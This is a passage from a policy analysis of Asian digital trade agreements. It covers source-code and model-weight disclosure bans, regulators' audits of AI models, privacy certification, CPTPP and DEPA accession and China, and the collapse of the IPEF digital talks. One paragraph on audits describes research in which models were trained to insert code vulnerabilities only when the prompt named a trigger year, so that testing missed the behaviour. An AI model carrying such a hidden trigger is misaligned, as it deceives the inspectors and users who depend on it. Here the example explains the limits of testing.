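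The United States withdrew its source code proposal at the WTO in 2023 but returned to the subject in its reciprocal trade agreements. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from an association of technology companies, found a ban on forcing companies to hand over source code in all ten agreements concluded by August 2026. Malaysia's is article 3.4 of WTI's *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*. It bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. Malaysia also cannot make them buy, use or favour a particular technology. Indonesia's agreement has the same ban with fewer exceptions.

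These articles impose obligations only on the United States' trading partners. In Taiwan's agreement, the United States merely affirms that it has no such requirements for Taiwanese companies.

| Agreement | What governments may not demand | Who is protected | When regulators can get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Owners from other member countries | No express right of access, but they can order changes |
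| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Owners from other member countries | For a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding |
| EU–Singapore | Source code | Owners from the other party | For an investigation, inspection or similar proceeding, before or after sale |
| US–Malaysia | Technology, production processes, source code and other proprietary knowledge | American companies and individuals | Same as USMCA, with further exceptions for critical infrastructure and financial supervision |
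| US–Indonesia | Same as US–Malaysia | American companies and individuals | Same as USMCA |

The newest wording matters for AI because source code reveals fairly little about what a modern model will do. The model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The CPTPP probably does not protect weights, because they are not instructions that a programmer wrote. A company could try to describe them as an algorithm under the USMCA, although they are not really "expressed" in the source code. The phrase "other proprietary knowledge" in the Malaysian agreement almost certainly covers them.

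The exception for regulators was not broadened in the same way and still mentions only source code and algorithms. On a literal reading, Malaysia could demand a few thousand lines of code for an inspection but not the model weights that the code runs.

### The dispute over audits

European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2025), a network of campaign groups, argues that these bans obstruct the oversight of software and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for what algorithms do, even though the exceptions allow access in theory. Critics worry most about the bans' effect on audits before release. A regulator that has to wait for an investigation may see the code of a faulty diagnostic model only after patients have been harmed.

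Defenders answer that regulators keep the access they need. CCIA says all ten American agreements let authorities require code for investigations, inspections and court cases. This is a good answer for most of the Southeast Asian laws that Mahusin and Prilliadi describe. Indonesia requires suppliers of custom software for the public sector to hand over the code or deposit it with a third party, but its agreement with the United States exempts government procurement. In Malaysia, investigators with a magistrate's warrant can compel access to encrypted data, including source code where necessary, which easily fits the exception for a specific investigation.

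However, CCIA's description of the bans' purpose supports the critics. It says the bans prevent regulators from using "licensing, certification, or market entry requirements" to force companies to disclose sensitive intellectual property. An inspection before sale is a market entry requirement, so if CCIA is right, the exception cannot cover every such inspection without defeating the bans' purpose.

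### A rule that every high-risk model must pass inspection

Suppose Malaysia bars companies from selling AI models for medical diagnosis, hiring or lending until a regulator has inspected them. Such a rule is realistic for the region, because Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Whether Malaysia's rule would break a trade agreement depends on what the inspectors ask for.

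Malaysian inspectors could test a diagnostic AI model by running it on several thousand old scans, with the developer's permission, and comparing its answers with the confirmed diagnoses. This requires no source code, so the CPTPP's ban on demanding source code would not apply. The United States could argue that Malaysia was demanding "access to a particular technology", but the argument looks weak if inspectors see only what a paying customer would see.

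Article 2.2 of the US–Malaysia agreement could be a bigger obstacle to testing. It requires Malaysia to admit American goods that meet the applicable US or international standards, without imposing "additional conformity assessment requirements". If an American manufacturer built the diagnostic model into a scanner, Malaysia probably couldn't require the scanner to pass its own test. The article covers only goods, so Malaysia could still test the same model if the company sold it as an online service.

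Testing can also miss hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Inspectors who tested the models only with the year 2023 would have missed this. They would not have found it in the source code either, because the behaviour was in the models' weights.

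Article 14.17 of the CPTPP would bar Malaysia from demanding source code from an Australian developer, unless Malaysia could rely on a general exception, such as the one for health. The ban covers only mass-market software, so a model built specially for one hospital would probably fall outside it. To use the exception for a standard product, Malaysia would have to prove that it needed the code, and Australia would propose tests as a less restrictive alternative. Malaysia would then have to explain concretely what its inspectors could learn from the code that they could not learn from tests.

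For an American developer, the argument would depend on the meaning of "specific". Malaysia could argue that each inspection is specific because an official examines one identified model. It could add that "inspection" and "examination" would mean little if the exception covered only suspected violations. The United States could reply that a requirement that applies to every product is general by definition. If it counted as specific, any government could revive forced disclosure by calling it an inspection.

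The American reading seems somewhat better, because it leaves the ban with a purpose, but no tribunal is known to have settled the question. No tribunal would settle it under this agreement, which lets the United States respond under its own law if it considers that Malaysia has not complied. The further exceptions would let Malaysia demand access in a few cases, such as to software that runs a power grid or to a lending model whose errors might threaten a bank's stability. A hiring model would fit neither exception, and the main text of the agreement has no general exception for health like the CPTPP's.

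Malaysia's position would be weakest if it demanded a model's weights before sale, because the ban appears to cover weights and the exception for inspections does not. Demanding them after a complaint would be safer, since an order to a company already in the market is not obviously a condition for doing business there.

Singapore could adopt the same rule for European developers with much less risk. Its agreement with the EU lets regulators and the bodies that certify products, including private ones that act for the government, demand source code "either prior to or following" sale. Singapore would still need a legitimate aim and safeguards against leaks. Mahusin and Prilliadi urged ASEAN to use DEFA to allow access both before and after sale. That would settle the dispute over "specific" with little burden on developers, who would keep their protection against leaks.

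The critics are therefore right about the American wording, at least when a government wants the code or weights of every high-risk model. Defenders have the better argument about testing a model's behaviour and investigating it after release, which are probably the more common kinds of audit.

### What a Chinese developer would face

The articles that name AI treat Chinese and American developers alike, because they oblige companies to do nothing.

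The CPTPP's ban on requiring source code disclosure does not favour American companies over Chinese ones. Neither country is a member, so a member such as Vietnam can demand code from OpenAI and DeepSeek on the same terms. A company from either country might gain protection by transferring ownership of its software to a genuine subsidiary in Singapore. If China joined and the United States stayed out, Chinese developers would have protection that American ones lacked. China would in turn have to stop requiring disclosure as a condition of selling other members' mass-market software.

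The reciprocal agreements allow governments to treat Chinese developers differently from American ones, but do not require it. Malaysia can require Alibaba to submit source code and weights before it sells a hiring model, while article 3.4 would probably prevent Malaysia from demanding the same of an American competitor. Malaysia could instead test every model without asking for code, or drop its inspection rule because it could not apply the rule to American companies. Either choice would leave Chinese developers no worse off than American ones, and the second would let their models go on sale uninspected. If Malaysia inspected only Chinese models, it would have to explain why an American hiring model was less likely to discriminate, and China might complain under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule.

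Even a one-sided inspection might do Chinese companies little harm. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a regulator can download and study them without asking the companies for access. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and have more to lose from a rule that requires disclosure. The clause is therefore likely to do more to protect American companies' secrets than to keep Chinese models out. Malaysia cannot make an American company use a Chinese model, but its ministries can buy one, because article 3.4 does not apply to government procurement.

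## Deciding who may join: privacy certification, the CPTPP and DEPA

Governments usually cite trust when they explain why data should move freely to some countries and not to others. They may distrust a company, which could leak or misuse the data, or the government with authority over it, which could seize the data. Ordinary privacy rules can deal with careless companies. Distrust of a government is harder to write into a rule, and is mostly expressed in decisions about membership. Because existing members choose whom to admit, they can keep a country out of an agreement that is formally open to everyone.

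### From "data free flow with trust" to a separate forum

Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, proposed "data free flow with trust" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. He wanted anonymous medical, industrial and traffic data to cross borders freely, but wanted careful protection for personal data, intellectual property and anything that bears on national security. G20 leaders, including Xi Jinping, adopted the phrase in Osaka that June. This committed China to little, because the leaders also agreed that countries should respect domestic legal frameworks. China also signed a separate declaration on the digital economy at the summit, though India, Indonesia and South Africa refused.

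The phrase took on a more specific meaning in smaller groups that China does not belong to. In December 2022, members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, agreed on principles for when a government may obtain personal data from companies, such as a clear legal basis and independent oversight. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and American officials often cite it as a reason to keep data away from Chinese companies. Allies also distrust one another. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance.

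Privacy certification also moved out of China's reach. In 2011 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes China, the United States and Taiwan, set up the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR). This is a voluntary scheme in which an outside body checks a company's privacy practices against a common standard. China never took part, but it or Russia could have blocked changes to the scheme because APEC works by consensus.

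In April 2022 the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan announced a separate Global CBPR Forum. According to *APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules Go Global*, a note by the law firm Hunton, the new system would build on the APEC one but run independently and accept members from outside the region. The stated purpose was wider membership, but the move also ended any say China had over the scheme, and it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

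### How a company gets certified

Suppose a hotel chain in Singapore wants the certificate. It applies to an "accountability agent", an outside organisation that the Forum has recognised. The chain has to show what it tells guests about their data, how it secures that data, whether guests can see and correct it, and what it requires of its contractors. The agent checks the answers against the Forum's requirements and asks the chain to fix any gaps. If the chain passes, it can display the Forum's mark. A company that only handles data on other companies' instructions, such as a payroll processor, can get a companion certificate.

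The standard is becoming stricter. The Global CBPR Forum's *Annual Report 2025 2026* (2026) describes an expansion from 50 to 57 requirements, with more on children's data, risk assessment and telling people about breaches.

A company that breaks its promises can face action by the privacy regulator in its home country. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against an American maker of vaporisers that had falsely claimed to hold the APEC certificate.

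The certificate does not override any country's law, so its value depends on the law of the country that the data leaves. Singapore and Japan accepted the APEC version as a basis for transfers. Where the certificate is accepted, the hotel chain could send guest records to a certified booking company in California without writing special contract terms. When the new certificates launched in June 2025, Inside Privacy expected several jurisdictions to recognise them in the same way (*Global CBPR and PRP Certifications Launched*). The EU does not treat them as sufficient under its privacy law.

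The hotel chain could still send the records to an uncertified company in Shanghai if it used a suitable contract, but this would take more paperwork than sending them to a certified one.

The audit also does not address the fear that governments will obtain data from companies, which only the choice of members can reflect. A certified company must still obey lawful demands from its own authorities, whether in Washington or Singapore. Passing all 57 requirements would show that a Chinese company handled data carefully, but not what it would do if Chinese intelligence officers asked for a copy.

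### Ten members and about 100 companies

The Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* page lists ten members: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"), the United States and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data protection law. The Dubai centre joined in October 2025 and was the first member from outside APEC. Britain, Bermuda, Mauritius and Nigeria are associates, which take part in meetings but do not set policy. Singapore and the Philippines are the only members from Southeast Asia, where competition with China is supposed to matter most. Thailand has said it intends to join.

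According to the Global CBPR Forum, about 100 companies held certificates at the June 2025 launch, covering more than 2,000 entities, most of them presumably subsidiaries. That is a modest total 12 years after IBM received the first APEC certificate in 2013. One reason is that certification is open only to companies headquartered in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan or the United States, according to the Forum's *Privacy Certifications* page. This excludes Chinese companies, but also Australian and Canadian ones, even though the governments of Australia and Canada are members.

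The Global CBPR Forum's *Membership Application* page says that "any jurisdiction" may seek membership. Its government has to accept the Forum's principles and show that its laws align with them. A privacy regulator has to join the Forum's enforcement network, and the jurisdiction has to either use an accountability agent or accept the certificates as a lawful basis for transfers. A committee reviews the application and sends a recommendation to the assembly of members, which decides by consensus.

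China is not known to have applied. It would have trouble with the principles, which favour the free flow of data, and it has built its own certification system. Even if its laws were very different, it would need both the United States and Taiwan to agree.

Alibaba Cloud may already be certified through part of its group outside China, probably a Singapore subsidiary. Its *Global CBPR* page suggests this by presenting the certification to customers and linking to the directory of certified companies. If the subsidiary is certified, a large Chinese cloud company has obtained the Forum's certification even though the Forum has kept the Chinese government out of its decisions.

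### How a country joins the CPTPP

The CPTPP offers much more than a privacy mark, including lower tariffs and enforceable rights for companies. Under article 5, "any State or separate customs territory" may join on terms it agrees with the members. A separate customs territory runs its own trade policy but need not be a recognised state. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory and can apply to join the CPTPP as one too.

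An applicant to the CPTPP first consults each member informally, then sends a formal request to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's official records. The CPTPP Commission, where every member has a seat, decides whether to open talks. If it agrees, it sets up a working group. The applicant then explains which of its laws already comply with the treaty and which it will change. It also makes offers on tariffs, services, investment and government purchasing. Once the working group is satisfied, the Commission approves the terms, and the governments complete their own legal procedures. Britain took almost four years from its request to its entry in December 2024.

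The Commission decides by consensus both whether to open talks and whether to accept their result. A single reluctant member can hold up an application without casting a public vote or giving a reason. Members have therefore been able to avoid rejecting China by not setting up a working group.

In July 2023 CPTPP ministers agreed on the Auckland Principles for choosing among applicants. Applicants must be ready to meet the treaty's high standards and have a record of keeping their trade commitments, and the members must reach consensus on admitting them. An applicant can change its laws and, more slowly, improve its record, but it can do much less about a member that opposes its entry.

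### China and Taiwan apply six days apart

China applied to join the CPTPP on 16 September 2021, and Taiwan applied on 22 September. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and opposes Taiwan's application. Whichever joined first could veto the other, so members cannot treat the two applications as separate technical questions and have found it easiest to act on neither.

| Applicant | Applied | Position in early December 2026 |
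|---|---|---|
| Britain | February 2021 | Member since December 2024 |
| China | September 2021 | No working group |
| Taiwan | September 2021 | No working group |
| Costa Rica | August 2022 | Finished its talks, then withdrew in October 2026 |
| Uruguay | December 2022 | In talks, which members agreed to open in November 2025 |
| Indonesia | September 2024 | Working group approved in November 2026 |

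Later applicants have overtaken both China and Taiwan. In November 2025 the members declared that the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia were in line with the Auckland Principles. In June 2026 the CPTPP's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Expansion, Implementation, and Cooperation* (2026) announced preparatory discussions with all three and did not mention China or Taiwan. The members approved working groups for the three in Hanoi on 27 November 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). Britain, itself an applicant three years earlier, is now helping to set the terms for the Philippines and will chair its accession talks, according to Business Quarter's *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks* (2026).

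Two other decisions in Hanoi affect China. Tuoi Tre News reports that members will negotiate updates to several parts of the treaty, including e-commerce. If they tighten the data articles, China will have to accept stricter rules to join than those in force when it applied, and it will have had no say in them. The members also set up a platform for cooperation on economic coercion. Australia, Canada and Japan have accused China of using trade restrictions to punish them in political disputes.

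Fear of such punishment is also one reason why Taiwan's application has stalled, so China has influenced admissions from outside the pact. Michael Reilly, who represented Britain in Taipei from 2005 to 2009, argues in Newtalk's *台灣申入CPTPP* (2026) that members will not spend much political effort on Taiwan unless the gains clearly exceed the risks, which include economic coercion by Beijing. For most of them, he says, trade with Taiwan is not large enough to justify the risk. A headline in Japan's Mainichi newspaper blamed China for blocking Taiwan's long-held wish to join, as 胡 (2026) reported on 1 December in *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP*.

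Taiwan's case fits poorly with the idea that high standards determine who gets in. Taiwan has no political objection to free data flows, is a founding member of the Global CBPR Forum, and signed a digital trade arrangement with Britain in 2025. Yet CPTPP members have still not let it show whether its laws comply.

Some countries are outside the CPTPP by choice. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, ordered his government not to apply that year, so that it could talk further with farmers and fishermen who feared cheaper imports. He did so despite an official projection that joining would add 6.7 trillion won a year to manufacturing output, according to The Korea Times' *Lee orders Korea not apply for CPTPP membership this year* (2026). Newtalk reports that Costa Rica withdrew just before signing, partly because its farmers were angry. For both governments, the drawbacks of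 membership had little to do with data. China would also have to satisfy members on state-owned companies, subsidies and labour rights, which may be harder for it than the digital chapter.

### China's longer wait at DEPA

DEPA has no chapters on those subjects, so the digital question is easier to isolate there. South Korea asked to join in September 2021 and became a member in May 2024. China applied in November 2021, and the members opened a working group on its application in August 2022. More than four years after China applied, the members are not known to have admitted it.

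China has had a chance to negotiate its entry to DEPA, which it has not had with the CPTPP. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore responded to its request by beginning the ordinary process, in which the applicant explains how it would comply and the members decide by consensus whether they are satisfied.

While China was waiting to join, the March 2024 protocol made DEPA's data articles enforceable, so Beijing must now consider the risk of a case against its data laws. Members may have made the change for reasons unrelated to China, but it probably made admission harder.

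Zhou and Wang, in *China can set the rules and counter US moves*, write that Chinese analysts favoured the application because they expected membership to give China a larger part in writing rules and to strengthen ties with partners such as Singapore against American containment. Zhou Nianli, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, had warned that Washington would try to dominate the region's digital rules and exclude China.

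### Should the members let China in?

Ken Heydon, a former Australian trade official, argues in Asia Times that China should be admitted to the CPTPP. He says China has to be part of developing digital rules, and that the CPTPP would oblige it to permit freer data flows. He worries that a bilateral deal between China and ASEAN would instead spread China's restrictive approach to its neighbours. Malaysia and Singapore have welcomed China's interest in the pact.

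The strongest form of the argument is that members have the most leverage before they admit an applicant, because they can ask it to change its laws first. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted several obligations that did not bind existing members. CPTPP governments could similarly ask it to publish a complete list of the "important data" that needs approval to leave the country, or to stop requiring ordinary retailers to store customer records in China. If China refused, they could end the talks and would have lost little except time.

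David Feith, a former State Department official, opposed admitting China because he expected it to break the rules and weaken them from within. The self-judging security exception gives this view some support, as does Gao and Chen's *The regime complex for digital trade in Asia and China's engagement* (2024). They conclude from official documents and other sources that China liberalises digital trade in some settings and stays conservative in others, and that its emphasis on security may impede comprehensive rules for the region. On this evidence, China would probably accept a free-flow clause with wide exceptions and resist any attempt to narrow them.

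However, admitting China would not necessarily leave the other members worse off on data, even if it relied heavily on exceptions. It has no obligations to them under the CPTPP now, and RCEP lets it judge its own restrictions. Even partial compliance would be a gain, for example if a panel could review the many restrictions that China does not describe as security measures. The harm would come if other members copied China's use of the security exception.

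The more serious objection is that China would have a seat on the Commission, where it could block Taiwan's entry, the United States' return and any amendment that made the data articles stricter. If admitting China proved to be a mistake, members could not easily correct it, because the treaty has no procedure for expelling a government. A promise to admit Taiwan on the same day as China would remove the veto over Taiwan, but Beijing is very unlikely to accept that.

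Heydon is mostly concerned with what China would have to do at home, while the objection about votes concerns what China could stop other members from doing. Someone who accepts both points could favour opening talks, since a working group gives China no vote, but oppose admission unless the terms were exceptionally good. Members would then have to be willing to refuse China at the end, and a public refusal after years of negotiation might provoke Beijing more than silence does.

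### Whether a high standard is exclusion

Defenders of the CPTPP can argue that it excludes nobody, because the text does not mention China and every applicant has to meet the same rules. On this view, China has kept itself out by choosing laws that conflict with those rules.

Accession talks can test an applicant's data laws only if members let the applicant begin them. China has had that chance at DEPA but not at the CPTPP, where a working group would examine its laws. In 2023, Heydon described Indonesia as moving towards tighter data localisation, yet CPTPP members have now agreed to open talks with it. They also appear not to have challenged Vietnam's localisation decree. If data laws were the deciding factor, both countries should have faced more difficulty.

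Members have other legitimate reasons to treat China differently. Under the Auckland Principles, they consider an applicant's record, and in 2020 China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine during a political dispute. It lifted them by early 2024, but Australia might reasonably want longer proof of good behaviour. China's economy is also far larger than any other applicant's, so its failure to comply would do more damage. Even so, the requirement for consensus is not a neutral test, because a member can withhold consent to protect its farmers, please Washington or avoid a quarrel over Taiwan without outsiders knowing its reason.

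A demanding rule is therefore not exclusionary if any country that meets it can join. The CPTPP's data articles come close to meeting that condition, but its admission procedure allows a veto even of an applicant that complies in full. The Global CBPR Forum has the same weakness.

Keeping China out of the CPTPP leaves the agreement's members free to buy from Chinese companies. The third-country clauses in recent American bilateral deals, by contrast, can limit what a partner does with China. Exclusion from the CPTPP hurts the Chinese government more than Chinese companies, because the government has no vote on new members or on the next version of the data rules.

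## The US attempt to build a digital bloc in Asia, 2021 to 2024

The United States has no vote in the CPTPP either, because it left the pact's predecessor in 2017. From 2021 the Biden administration looked for a way to shape Asia's digital rules without returning to the pact. It gathered a group of countries that did not include China and offered them no tariff cuts. The attempt broke down in late 2023, when the United States withdrew its own proposals on data.

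### A pact that Congress would not have to approve

According to The Japan Times (2021), the digital agreement that White House officials discussed in July 2021 was politically attractive at home because it would not need a vote in Congress, where progressive Democrats had blocked trade deals for years and few Republicans still wanted broad ones. It might also avoid some of the usual opposition from labour unions. Kurt Campbell, the White House's top official for Asia, said that month that the administration was looking into "what might be possible on the digital front".

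The possible members were Japan, Canada, Chile, Malaysia, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. All seven had signed the CPTPP, so they had already accepted its rules on data flows and localisation. An agreement with them would have brought the United States back under rules its own negotiators had largely written, but it would have changed nothing in Indonesia or Thailand.

Officials in Washington also disagreed about the plan. Davis (2021), in *U.S.-Asia Digital Pact Held Up by Squabble Among Biden Officials*, reported that the National Security Council and the State Department wanted to set digital rules for Asia, possibly including AI standards, but a quarrel with trade officials was slowing the work. Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, had promised a "worker-centered" trade policy, and an agreement that large technology companies wanted was hard to present in those terms.

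In Asia, the main objection concerned China. Deborah Elms, who ran the Asian Trade Centre in Singapore, said that if the deal became a way to contain China it would be "dead in the water" (South China Morning Post's *US anti-China digital trade deal seen as ‘dead in the water’*). The newspaper noted that governments in the region had largely resisted American calls to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, and that Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily in Southeast Asia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) warned in *Digital Trade Agreements Present New Opportunities in Southeast Asia* that countries in the region would want to avoid a "walled garden" that shut out Chinese capital.

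Elms argued in the Asian Trade Centre's *An American Digital Trade Agreement* that Asian governments would first ask what an American agreement would add, since nearly every Asian trade agreement of the past decade already covered digital trade. Many of the existing provisions were new, and no government had yet brought a dispute under them. Higher commitments, with the strong enforcement that Washington preferred, might be too much to ask. Even governments that found some Chinese practices hard to deal with might refuse to sign up to "containment".

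### Four pillars and no tariff cuts

President Joe Biden launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) in Tokyo on 23 May 2022 with 12 partners, and Fiji joined a few days later. Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary, said it would offer "an alternative to China's approach", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Launches Indo-Pacific Economic Framework with 12 Partners*. Seven of ASEAN's then ten members joined anyway, including Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

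This is weak evidence against the prediction that Asian governments would stay away. Joining IPEF committed a government only to start talks, and each could choose which subjects to discuss. The talks never got far enough for any government to have to decide whether to accept binding data rules in an American-led group without China.

IPEF divided its negotiations into four pillars. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF)* (2024) explains that countries could conclude an agreement under one pillar without waiting for the others. India stayed out of the trade pillar, which left 13 countries in it.

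| Pillar | Main subjects | US lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Digital economy, labour, environment, agriculture, customs procedures | USTR | No agreement |
| Supply chains | Shortages and disruptions | Commerce Department | In force since February 2024 |
| Clean economy | Clean energy, infrastructure, climate finance | Commerce Department | In force since October 2024 |
| Fair economy | Tax and corruption | Commerce Department | In force since October 2024 |

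None of the pillars offered partners new market access, such as lower tariffs on their exports. Tai regarded tariff cuts as a tool of an earlier era that had helped some industries, harmed others and left supply chains vulnerable. The Congressional Research Service reports the counterargument that partners would have less reason to accept demanding American provisions without tariff cuts in return.

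The commitments were also weaker than those in an ordinary trade agreement. IPEF would have some monitoring but not the usual dispute settlement. The administration did not promise to submit the commitments to Congress, so partners had to consider whether the next president would honour them.

The digital talks were part of the trade pillar. USTR's *In Asia, President Biden and a Dozen Indo-Pacific Partners Launch the Indo-Pacific* (2022) promised "high-standard rules of the road", including standards on data flows and localisation. It also promised to address online privacy and the "discriminatory and unethical use of Artificial Intelligence". If the negotiators had followed earlier American texts, they would have asked Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines for commitments well beyond those in RCEP.

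The emphasis had changed by April 2023, when USTR (2023) summarised the digital text it had proposed. The summary covers consumer protection, AI, access to the internet and electronic transactions, but does not mention data flows, localisation or source code by name. The omissions may have been an early sign of doubt, although a four-paragraph summary could easily leave out such topics.

### October and November 2023

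The retreat began in IPEF. In early October 2023, Inside Trade's *IPEF members finalizing parts of trade pillar; some digital pieces on hold* reported that talks on the "thorny issues" had stopped before negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur.

On 25 October 2023 an American official told a meeting in Geneva that the United States no longer supported several of its proposals in the WTO's e-commerce talks, which involved about 90 members. The proposals would have protected cross-border data flows, banned requirements to store data locally and limited governments' power to demand source code. The United States also dropped a proposal against discriminating between digital products by origin. USTR (2023) explained that many countries were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold".

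The move surprised the other negotiators. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *WTO JSI Participants Shocked by US*, Canada and Britain expressed concern, and China asked for a detailed explanation. China had opposed several provisions in the withdrawn proposals, and one participant said that many of the remaining subjects seemed to be ones China had pushed. The group later finished a text without American support.

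Days after the Geneva meeting, the United States joined the other G7 trade ministers in declaring their "opposition to digital protectionism" and criticising unjustified localisation. The two positions are barely compatible, since a government can oppose localisation in general and still refuse to sign a binding ban on it. But the timing left other governments unsure what Washington wanted.

On 7 November, 12 Democratic members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, thanked Biden in a public letter for also suspending parts of the IPEF digital talks. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the digital discussions had largely stopped because the American position was unclear (*U.S. suspends Indo-Pacific talks on key aspects of digital trade*). The *IOG Economic Intelligence Report* (2023), from Japan's Institute of Geoeconomics, noted that Tai had offered neither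 a new position nor a date for one.

The administration had hoped to announce progress on trade at the APEC summit in San Francisco the following week. It postponed the announcement after criticism at home, according to The Jakarta Post's *US postpones Asia trade deal rollout after domestic fire* (2023). The countries in the trade pillar issued a statement listing progress on customs procedures, agriculture and technical assistance, but on digital trade it included only a general aim to build trust (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *APEC Summit Progress but No IPEF Trade Deal*).

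### Did the United States need room to regulate?

Tai gave her fullest explanation on 7 December, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Katherine Tai* (2023). She denied reversing the American position and said she had only withdrawn support for "three or four proposals" dating from 2019. She argued that the domestic debate had changed a great deal since then. The latest version of ChatGPT had shown people how fast AI was improving, and AI depended on data and computing power held by a few very large companies, nearly all American. The proposals would help determine whether companies or governments controlled where data went and when a company had to disclose its code. She said it would be "massive malpractice" to settle these questions in a trade agreement before the country had debated them.

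Warren and other progressive Democrats agreed. They argued that technology companies were using trade deals to block competition and privacy laws they could not defeat openly in Congress. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had long criticised American trade agreements, also preferred no trade pillar to a bad one.

Senator Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for trade, called the decision a "win for China" and said it abandoned democratic allies (*USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), by the law firm Wiley). Republicans on his committee accused USTR of misleading Congress. Business associations told the White House that the abandoned rules supported American innovation and that forced disclosure of source code could help hackers (the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023)).

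Meredith Broadbent, a former trade official, argued in CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* that Congress had endorsed the old position when it approved the USMCA by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. But members were voting on the whole treaty, which also covered cars, farm goods and Mexican labour law. Broadbent's complaint about process is stronger. She found no sign that USTR had consulted other agencies, except perhaps the Justice Department, before it overturned a policy they had all been defending.

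In *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation rejected Tai's main reason. How far Tai was right depends on which law Congress might want to pass. An ordinary privacy law would probably have been allowed under the old proposals if they had contained the usual public policy exception. A competition law that applied equally to all large platforms would rarely have fallen under the data rules. A requirement that AI companies hand over source code before release was more likely to conflict with the proposals, because American texts let regulators demand code only for a "specific" investigation or inspection.

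Even for source code, Tai could have taken the less drastic step of proposing wider exceptions, as the EU did for privacy and for inspections before sale. That would have kept the United States in the negotiation and shown its partners what it wanted. The withdrawal also left the USMCA and the agreement with Japan unchanged, so Congress kept its existing obligations and only avoided owing the same ones to more countries. By the time Biden left office in January 2025, Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor a broad law on AI, so it had made little use of the freedom to legislate that Tai wanted to protect.

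Tai hardly mentioned China in her account. When the interviewer asked whether Chinese positions had influenced the decision, she talked about American regulation. On national security generally, she described herself as "a backup singer" to the secretaries of state and defence. Security officials had wanted a digital pact since 2021 to counter China, but USTR wrote the text, and Tai gave priority to the domestic argument over technology companies. According to TRAILS's *The US-Led Digital Trade World Order Is Under Attack*, the National Security Council held meetings in December 2023 to reconsider the decision.

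### How Japan, Singapore and Australia reacted

These three governments had the most reason to feel let down, because they were running the WTO talks together and had backed the American proposals. None of them commented on the withdrawal at the Geneva meeting.

After the first day of talks in San Francisco, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that there were "big differences in position" on trade, though he saw progress in areas such as paperless customs documents (The Japan Times (2023)). He was referring to the whole trade pillar and did not blame the United States. In a statement from his ministry, METI, he said that Japan wanted to continue discussing the digital economy.

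Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, told the other leaders that the trade pillar was "an integral part" of IPEF and of American engagement in the region. According to the transcript, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the IPEF Leaders' Meeting 2023*, he added that governments needed time to settle delicate questions and to pick "the best moment" to commit, a tactful reference to an American election year.

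A week after Reuters reported that the digital talks had largely stopped, Australia's trade minister, Don Farrell, said in an *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Radio National* (2023) that he hoped ministers would approve the digital provisions within a day or two. He had also told Giannini, an Australian reporter, that hell would freeze over before the Americans returned to the CPTPP. Australia therefore wanted to finish IPEF before the November 2024 election, reasoning that a new president would find a signed agreement hard to undo.

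None of the three governments gave up its own data rules. The CPTPP still bound them to one another, and Singapore and Australia also had their 2020 agreement. The United States lost more influence from the episode than they did, because they could continue without US participation.

### The agreements that survived

IPEF's members signed the supply chain agreement in San Francisco. It set up a council to plan for shortages, a network to handle emergencies and a board on labour rights. Farrell gave the example of the face mask shortage during the pandemic, when Australia could not make its own masks or buy them from its neighbours. Under the agreement, a country in that position could ask the other members for help through the network.

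The clean economy and fair economy agreements followed in June 2024. At an investment forum that month, members identified priority climate projects worth $23 billion, although identifying a project does not mean it will be financed. A further agreement created a council and a commission to oversee the framework and consider new members. None of the four agreements limits data localisation or protects data flows.

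President Trump promised during his campaign to abandon IPEF. He does not appear to have formally withdrawn from these agreements, but he has shown little interest in them. KNN India reports that the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, sees "little practical role in the near term" for a cooperative framework when Washington prefers tariffs and quick bilateral deals.

### Reciprocity or market access?

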